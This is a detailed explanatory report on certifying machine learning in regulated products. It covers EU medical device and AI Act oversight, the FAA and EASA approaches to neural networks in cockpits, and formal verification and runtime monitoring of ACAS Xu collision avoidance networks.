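Devices on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption avoids a rush to recertify old products. It may also discourage companies from improving them, since a major retraining could bring a device under the new rules.

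Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Most of the technical standards that companies need are still missing. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, is less concerned about the choice of section. It says developers would have faced the same requirements in Section B, but through device law.

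### The maker pays the notified body

Makers choose and pay their notified body, so a notified body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The FDA also charges companies fees, but a company seeking US approval can't take its application to another regulator.

The best-known failure of the European system involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while it held a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The auditors announced their visits in advance, so the company could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

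The Medical Device Regulation addresses this problem with unannounced visits and several other safeguards. Notified bodies must not advise the companies they assess, and their staff's pay must not depend on the results. A company can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and it has to disclose earlier refusals. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same company for more than three years in a row. National authorities check each notified body every year and can restrict or withdraw its designation.

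These rules make it harder for a company to shop around for an easy certificate or become too close to one auditor, but the notified body still has an interest in keeping its client. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict a review was, because most of the file is confidential. In DERM's case, NICE, which earns nothing from the company's choice of certifier, provided a useful second opinion. Its committee publicly identified the lack of equivalence tests and the shortage of data on darker skin. But NICE advises only the NHS, and a clinic elsewhere in Europe may have no comparable review to consult.

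Under the Commission's proposed revision of device law, certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead, as the law firm Bristows explains. The industry group MedTech Europe (2026) argues that this would let auditors concentrate on riskier products and companies with poor records. The proposal would also strengthen oversight of the notified bodies, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

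The proposal would also move some software into a lower class, where it would no longer need a notified body (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This software would then fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices, which covers only products that need third-party assessment. The revision is not yet law, and Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

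## A cruise altitude adviser: a neural network accepted for the cockpit

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel changes during a flight as the aircraft gets lighter and the winds shift. Collins Aerospace, a US maker of cockpit electronics, has a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests an altitude to the pilot. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins on the evidence that such a network needs.

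According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 industry conference that the goal was to test the certification path itself. The network gave pilots nothing new. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that engineers may choose a network for a task like this simply to save memory or computing time. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. Its engineers train the network on the ground and then freeze it.

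### Why the function is level D

Before building an aircraft function, engineers assess what could happen if it failed or gave a wrong output. The worst effect determines the design assurance level, which sets how much work the software standard DO-178C requires. One requirement concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
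|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and decision outcome, plus proof that each condition in a decision can change the outcome |
| B | Hazardous, such as a large loss of safety margin or a few deaths | Every statement and decision outcome |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | None |
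| E | No effect on safety | None |

The altitude adviser is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. A poor recommendation would usually just waste fuel, and air traffic control normally has to clear a change of altitude anyway. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function on which to work out the new types of evidence with the FAA. The FAA did not relax its requirements just because the network was one component of a larger program.

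The level applies only to this use. If an autopilot climbed to the recommended altitude without the pilot's approval, the engineers would have to repeat the safety assessment, and the same network might need a higher level.

### Why DO-178C fits neural networks badly

US airworthiness rules require essential equipment on airliners to work "under any foreseeable operating condition" (quoted in *So You Want to Put a Neural Network on an Airplane*, Cofer 2024). Companies normally show that software meets this requirement by following DO-178C, which is accepted by both the FAA and its EU counterpart, EASA. The standard assumes that people write down what the software must do and then write code that does it.

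Engineers can still require that a neural network never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's limit, but they don't write down much of the detail, such as how the best altitude depends on weight, wind and temperature. The network learns that from examples. If the examples include no heavy aircraft in strong headwinds, a requirement is effectively missing, and a reviewer who reads only the requirements document won't notice.

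The lack of traceability also removes a safeguard. In ordinary software, a reviewer can look for code that matches no requirement, since it might do something nobody asked for. A reviewer can't do this with a neural network, because there is no way to pick out which of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, serve no requirement.

Structural coverage also stops being informative. Suppose an ordinary program has separate branches for light, medium and heavy aircraft. A test with a light aircraft leaves two branches unused, so the coverage report shows that more tests are needed. Each neuron in a network instead performs the same calculation on every input:

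output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x values are the inputs, the w values and b are learned numbers, and f is a fixed function. A single test with a light aircraft runs this arithmetic in every neuron. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, even though nobody has tested a heavy aircraft.

At level D, however, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing down to the code. Cofer describes assurance at this level as treating the software as a "black box", where testers check little beyond whether the outputs meet the requirements. Collins therefore avoided the parts of the standard that suit neural networks least. This made the altitude adviser a sensible first project but a weak precedent for functions at level C and above.

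### What the FAA agreed to

Even at level D, Collins had to do more than cite DO-178C. The FAA considers machine learning "new and novel", according to Cofer, so a company has to agree with the agency on a means of compliance, a method of showing that a product meets the regulations. They record the agreement in an issue paper, a document that sets out a technical question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and how they resolved it.

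Collins started with a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. It also covered the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which sets out the means of compliance for the neural network version of Recommended Cruise Level. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

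An issue paper settles which evidence the FAA will accept. The manufacturer must still produce that evidence for a specific product and get the FAA to authorize its design and production. Installing the product in an aircraft requires further approval, because equipment that works in a laboratory may not work with that aircraft's sensors and displays.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed machine learning can be certified under existing processes, and Ford said "we proved it could be done". But neither account names a certified product or an aircraft that carries the network. Both accounts come at least partly from Collins, since Darren Cofer works there too. The FAA usually keeps issue papers confidential, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the agreed tests were.

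The FAA deliberately works case by case. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for starting with low-risk functions and using existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Under the roadmap, the agency will approve only frozen models at first. But other companies can't easily learn from a confidential agreement. A US House bill, the *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), would set criteria for issue papers. The FAA would also turn stable issue papers into public guidance, according to Congress.wiki's summary. In late September 2026, the agency had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

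### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably do its job. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no test figures for the altitude adviser, but invented ones can illustrate the requirements. Suppose the network calculates an altitude from the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the remaining distance.

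| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Possible requirement for the altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modeling data | Within 200 feet of the expected altitude in 99% of cases |
| Behavior | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | An altitude for weights of 40 to 80 tonnes, and a blank display for any other weight |
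| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | An average error of at most 100 feet on new cases |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs are wrong by over 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | At most 100 feet for a change of 1°C |
| Data completeness | Whether the modeling data cover all valid inputs | At least one example for every combination of input ranges |

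Collins's engineers can produce as many reference answers as they like, because the older algorithm can calculate the expected altitude for any combination of inputs. Developers of medical AI lack this advantage and may have to wait for a biopsy or pay three specialists to reach a consensus.

This makes the confidence requirement cheap to test. If a model's true rate of large errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n random test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5% when p is 1 in 1,000:

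n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 cases without a large error would therefore be enough, provided they reflect the conditions of real flights. Functions with extremely high reliability targets need far more evidence, such as formal proofs.

Data completeness is also manageable with only four inputs. If engineers divide each input into 20 ranges, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, and a computer could calculate an example for each. Cofer suggests this kind of dense testing for some simple systems. It would be impractical for a camera image with a million pixels.

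Meeting the behavior requirement would probably take some ordinary code around the network. A network returns a number even when the weight it receives is impossible, so other software has to check the inputs and blank the display when they are invalid.

Aircraft flying in the same direction typically use cruise levels 2,000 feet apart, so a small change in the network's output can cause a large change in the rounded recommendation. If the output rises from 34,990 to 35,010 feet, the recommendation could jump from 34,000 to 36,000. The older algorithm would have the same problem, so engineers should measure sensitivity before rounding.

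### EASA's learning assurance

The FAA started with individual projects, whereas EASA started with general guidance. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and has since issued a series of concept papers on what it expects from applicants. The papers center on learning assurance, which requires applicants to show that the data, the training and the model meet their requirements, and that the model can handle new inputs and is robust against small disturbances.

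EASA also groups AI systems by how they share work with people. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA adds a Level 0 for automated information processing that has no link to decisions.

AI Levels are separate from design assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. The altitude adviser would presumably be at AI Level 1 and design assurance level D. Another advisory tool at AI Level 1 could need a much higher design assurance level if following its bad advice might cause a crash.

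EASA expects developers to explain their systems to two audiences. Engineers and investigators need technical information about how the model produces its results, along with recorded data from its use. Pilots need an explanation they can act on during a flight. For example, an altitude adviser might show the expected fuel saving next to its recommendation.

### The W-shaped process, step by step

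Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side through increasingly broad tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for the trained model, which turns the drawing into a W. For the altitude adviser, the steps would be:

1. The engineers define what the network must do and the range of weights, temperatures and winds in which it must work.
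2. They collect or calculate examples, check them for errors and gaps, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They choose an architecture and train the network.
4. They test the trained network on examples it has never processed, including small changes to the inputs and values near the edge of the operational design domain.
5. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer, following conventional standards such as DO-178C.
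6. They test the converted network on the aircraft's hardware, and then as part of the complete system.

Steps 5 and 6 are necessary because engineers train networks on powerful computers with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. The onboard computer may have less memory and may round numbers differently. A network that passed every test in step 4 could therefore produce slightly different outputs in the cockpit. If the manufacturer later changes the onboard hardware, it has to work out which parts of the evidence are still valid.

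The FAA has also studied the W-shaped process, working with Daedalean, a Swiss startup, on a neural network that guides small aircraft to a runway using camera images. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, assessing the process was one of the project's main aims. In flight tests, the system identified both runways from its training data and runways that were new to it.

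### European rules in preparation

In aviation, as in some other sectors, the EU's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk systems through the sector's own law. On November 10, 2025, EASA published a proposal for doing this, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal should support the use of AI in the aviation domains named in the Act and make it possible to extend the specifications to others later.

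NPA 2025-07, the first part of the rules, covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA was still moving toward such requirements in September 2026.

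EASA's guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of its rules. On June 3, 2026, the agency released a draft of its third concept paper, with comments due by August 12. The draft adds Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The concept papers are not binding, but EASA can use them in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, its counterpart to an FAA issue paper.

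### A joint standard that stops at level C

Manufacturers would prefer a single standard that both authorities accept, as they already have for ordinary software. Two standards organizations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have had a joint committee working on AI in aviation since 2019. The committee's planned standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

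The first version of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known answers. It applies up to design assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. The altitude adviser would fit within these limits.

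The standard is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a later target of December 31, 2026. Companion reports with use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its new rules. The committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

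### How authorities review a project

Authorities don't wait for a finished product before they look at the evidence. Reviews of airborne software commonly have four stages:

- In the planning review, the authority checks the proposed design assurance level, standards and methods. For the altitude adviser, this is where the issue paper matters most.
- In the development review, it examines requirements and early design work. For a neural network, it would also need to look at the data and the training records.
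- In the verification review, it samples test cases and results, and checks how the engineers dealt with failures.
- In the final review, it confirms that the company has completed the work and that the tested version is the one going into the product.

The authority can delegate some reviews to qualified people, including company employees, and usually looks less closely at level D software. Early reviews are especially useful for machine learning because engineers who find a gap in the training data may have to collect new data and retrain the model. EASA recommends informal technical discussions before the formal process begins, to avoid late surprises.

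It is less clear how a company would update a network after approval. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the 2025 conference that periodic updates without full recertification might be possible, but that regulators and industry still had to define how. The FDA already has a mechanism for this in medical devices, the predetermined change control plan.

### Judging the process or the finished model

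According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern that the ED-324 draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. A team could document every step properly and still produce a poor network. Ford made a similar argument at the conference, saying Collins verifies a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, also wants regulators to focus on "end safety goals".

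Supporters of process standards can reply that tests reveal errors only in the situations they include. Rules for collecting and checking data make it more likely that the important situations are included. The committee also says its draft takes a performance-based approach, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

Whether testing the finished model is enough probably depends on the function. Testing is convincing for the altitude adviser because the older algorithm provides correct answers across the whole range of inputs. For a camera system that looks for other aircraft, people have to collect and label the images, so a good test result means little unless the authority knows the process used to choose them. Even the FAA's six characteristics include data completeness, which describes the data rather than the network.

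Another option is for the company to argue from explicit premises that its system has certain essential properties. Paul, Prince and colleagues explore this in a technical report for the FAA, using the example of an AI system that lines up an aircraft with the runway. Until the authorities agree on an approach, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could stop some companies from using machine learning at all. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the US and EU authorities recognize each other's findings.

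### Has EASA approved its first system?

Predictions of a first European approval have repeatedly been too early. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft about nearby traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that runway overrun alerting was a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Overrun alerts warn pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

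In July 2026 EASA did approve such a system, for Embraer's E2 family of airliners, but the reports of the approval do not mention machine learning. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers to "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based".

This kind of prediction needs only ordinary physics. An aircraft that touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs v² ÷ (2a) to stop. At 70 meters per second and a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, that is 1,225 meters, which the software can compare with the remaining runway. A real system has to allow for wind, slope and a wet surface, but it can do so without a neural network. The Embraer approval is therefore not good evidence that EASA has certified machine learning.

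In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA said companies were "already" exploring AI assistance for aircrew, but it named no approved system. That month, companies were still demonstrating cockpit AI in Cologne. EASA had probably not approved a machine-learning function for the cockpit by then, although a supplier could have received an approval without announcing it.

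## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

A bad recommendation from the altitude adviser would usually just waste fuel, but a bad instruction from a collision avoidance system could steer one aircraft into the path of another. Collision avoidance systems therefore need a higher design assurance level and much stronger evidence.

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones, that choose their instructions from large numerical tables. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu tables into small neural networks, which have become a standard test case for formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system has a stated property. The networks are research prototypes and are not part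 of the approved ACAS X products. An approval of the tables would not cover them.

### How the tables became networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains how the tables are made. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a series of steps, in which the next situation depends partly on the chosen action and partly on chance. They set penalties for collisions and disruptive alerts. A computer then works backward from the end of the encounter to calculate a score for every action in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the action with the best score.

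ACAS Xu's table for horizontal maneuvers has five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Seven quantities describe the situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, or intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
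- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The table covers 120 million combinations of these quantities, with five scores for each, or 600 million scores in total. Engineers had already thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimate that older avionics could handle about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

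A neural network can approximate the table in 2.4 megabytes. When trained with an ordinary measure of error to match the scores as closely as possible, the network reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories, because a tiny error can change which advisory ranks first. Adding a larger penalty for errors that could change the order raised this to between 90% and 94%.

The single network also needed 50 times as much computing time as the table, a problem for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. The researchers therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run in a given situation.

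In 10 million simulated encounters, the table had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.47 per 10,000. The first set of 45 networks had a rate of 1.85, about a quarter higher. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, slightly better than the table. The difference is about 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters and may be due to chance. The final networks also reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

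### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The calculation behind the altitude adviser's confidence requirement works for any system that has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. Setting the chance of a perfect record to 5% gives a 95% upper bound for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

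p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers had previously tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a particular fault never appeared in that many encounters, it could still occur in up to 2 per million, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

The usual target for catastrophic failures of airliner systems is less than one in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

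By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion flight hours without a failure. The fleet in the example flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so it would need 900 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, the new version would start with no flight hours.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

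Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how reliability improves as engineers fix faults. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12.

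Faster computers have made longer simulations possible. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has shifted the limits of testing, but argue that other doubts then become more important. The simulator may be wrong. If simulated drones turned faster than real ones, for example, even a billion simulated encounters would be little help. The program that decides which outputs count as failures may also be wrong.

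These limits apply equally to conventional software. Aviation authorities approve it mainly because it was developed through a disciplined process. Littlewood and Strigini criticize this approach because good practice does not guarantee such a low failure rate. Some engineers reply that authorities are right not to demand a demonstration that nobody can provide. The same process provides weaker evidence for neural networks, and a proof about the trained network could fill part of this gap.

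### How a proof can cover every input

Testing checks some inputs, while a verification tool covers every input in a stated range. The engineer writes a property as a set of input bounds and a forbidden output, and the tool searches for an input within those bounds that leads to that output. The result is a counterexample if the tool finds such an input, or a proof if it shows that none exists. The tool may also run out of time and give no answer.

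The ACAS Xu networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and returns the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each unit is therefore either on or off. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. A tool can split the problem into cases according to which units are on and solve each separately.

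For example, suppose a network with two units calculates a warning score s from the distance d to an intruder, in thousands of feet:

h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 1.5)

s = 2 − 3h₁ + 6h₂

The score must be at least 1 whenever the intruder is within 2,000 feet. The input bounds are therefore 0 ≤ d ≤ 2, and the forbidden output is s < 1. A tester who tries distances of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 feet gets a score of 2 every time. The case splits give a different picture:

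| First unit | Second unit | Possible distances | Formula for s | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| On | Off | 1 to 1.5 | 5 − 3d | 0.5 |
| On | On | 1.5 to 2 | 3d − 4 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

At 1,500 feet the score is only 0.5, so the property is false and d = 1.5 is a counterexample.

Suppose the engineers retrain the network and get s = 2 − h₁ + 2h₂. With both units off, the score is still 2. With only the first unit on, it is 3 − d, which is at least 1.5. With both on, it is d, which is also at least 1.5. These cases cover every distance from 0 to 2,000 feet, so they prove the property for the retrained network.

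A quicker proof avoids splitting the problem into cases. Within the input bounds, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, so s must be at least 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. If the requirement were a score of at least 1.2, this calculation would be inconclusive. It combines the value of h₁ at 2,000 feet with the value of h₂ at 1,500 feet, which can't occur together. The tool would then have to split the problem, as before.

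With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many are impossible or irrelevant, and a good tool eliminates large groups at once. But Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Reluplex starts with trial values for all the units, including some that break the ReLU rule, and repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to work out the state of all the others.

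Reluplex was tested on an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks of only about 20 units. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

One of the ten properties concerns an intruder coming almost straight at the drone. Its input bounds were a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. The forbidden output was "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested it. The results for this property and five others were:

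| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the "clear of conflict" score below a set limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| An oncoming intruder straight ahead never leads to "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
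| An intruder far enough away leads to "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 50 hours |
| A large vertical separation never leads to a strong turn | 1 | Time-out | – |
| After a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, the advisory is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The times exclude runs that timed out. Across all ten properties, the researchers tried 171 property-network combinations and got 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five time-outs. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had already shown. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

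### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026.

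The 2026 competition included the original ACAS Xu networks and properties. These made up 186 problems, including tests of the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186, with less than two minutes for each problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The solved problems included the five that Reluplex couldn't finish in 2017.

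The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like the quick calculation above, it first calculates bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Modern graphics processors can calculate bounds for many cases at once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

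The tools did less well on networks that classify images. On one set of 200 image problems, the best tool solved 80%. On another set of 60, chosen partly for their difficulty, the best tool solved 63%.

Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, while a tool still in early development made 955, partly because of a bug in the way it reported counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check unless the tool also produces a proof that a separate program can verify. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually, and an aviation authority would have good reason to ask for them too.

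### From a proved property to a safe aircraft

A verification tool can't check whether an engineer has written the right property. For 35 of 36 networks, Reluplex found counterexamples to the claim that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst option for a distant, slower intruder. The researchers later decided this behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which meant the property was wrong. A missing property is more dangerous because no tool will report it. For example, the proof about an oncoming intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away doesn't apply at 1,400 feet.

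Cofer describes a similar analysis of a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers would have missed this if they had checked only the first situation.

They therefore need a careful description of every situation in which the network has to work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for writing one and test it on pyCASX, another collision avoidance system that uses networks for compression. They developed the method because EASA makes the operational design domain central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining it.

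Rounding creates another gap, because a proof usually treats the network as exact mathematics, while a computer rounds nearly every calculation. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations to save time. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample very close to the limit could be valid or invalid depending on the software that ran the network. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving the property with a safety margin, if they know how large the rounding errors on the aircraft's computer can be.

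The network's inputs may also be wrong. If a sensor reports an intruder at 1,400 feet when it is really at 1,600, the proof for 1,500 to 1,800 feet no longer helps. ACAS Xu allows for uncertainty by considering several possible situations and averaging their scores, weighted by how likely each situation is. This makes the system more robust, but it can invalidate a proof about the network alone. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and the lowest score wins:

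| Intruder's position | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slightly left | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Slightly right | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In each position, the network correctly selects a turn, but after averaging, the system selects "clear of conflict". After proving that the network never gives this advisory for a nearby intruder, an engineer would still have to verify the averaging step.

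Each Reluplex result also concerns a single advisory, but a real encounter involves a new one every second. A drone that turns left, then right, then left again may stay on a collision course even if each advisory looks reasonable at the time. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories would prevent collisions. To answer that, engineers have to analyze the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the drone's path and the new position changes the next advisory. Some current tools can do this, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich, but the result still depends on assumptions about how quickly the drone turns and what the intruder does.

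Cameras make verification much harder. An engineer can specify a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet with two numbers, but no simple set of bounds describes every image that contains an aircraft. Researchers usually prove a more limited property called local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a particular image don't change the network's answer. Fog or a different camera angle can change the image far more than that. A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the original answer is correct. According to one of the 2026 problem sets, even a network trained to make such proofs easier classified 84% of ordinary images correctly but could be proved both correct and robust on only 66%.

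Cofer therefore distinguishes between networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs and networks that interpret images. He thinks engineers could eventually justify the first kind even at design assurance level A, with formal verification as part of the evidence. He does not expect complex networks to meet the same requirements yet. Collins and EASA have studied whether formal verification could satisfy some certification objectives, using a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts.

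### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers can also limit the damage a network could do by adding a runtime monitor, which checks the network's decisions during flight and switches control to a simpler backup system if they look unsafe. They then have to provide the strongest evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which they can build with conventional software. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones with complex functions, sets out principles for this approach.

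Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around another aircraft. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether each plan would keep them apart, and selected one. The demonstration included different types of encounter, a moving storm and an intentionally defective network.

The monitor must switch to the backup while there is still time to avoid a collision. If two aircraft are approaching each other at 500 feet per second and the backup needs 20 seconds to get clear, the monitor must switch while they are still at least 10,000 feet apart. Switching at 5,000 feet would be too late even if the backup worked perfectly. But if the monitor always switches at 30,000 feet, the network will rarely be in control and there will be little reason to have it.

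A monitor can also check whether the network's inputs lie within its operational design domain. For ACAS Xu, part of this check is comparing speeds and distances with fixed limits. If the network takes camera images, the monitor has to detect images that differ too much from the training images, and the detection method may itself be hard to verify.

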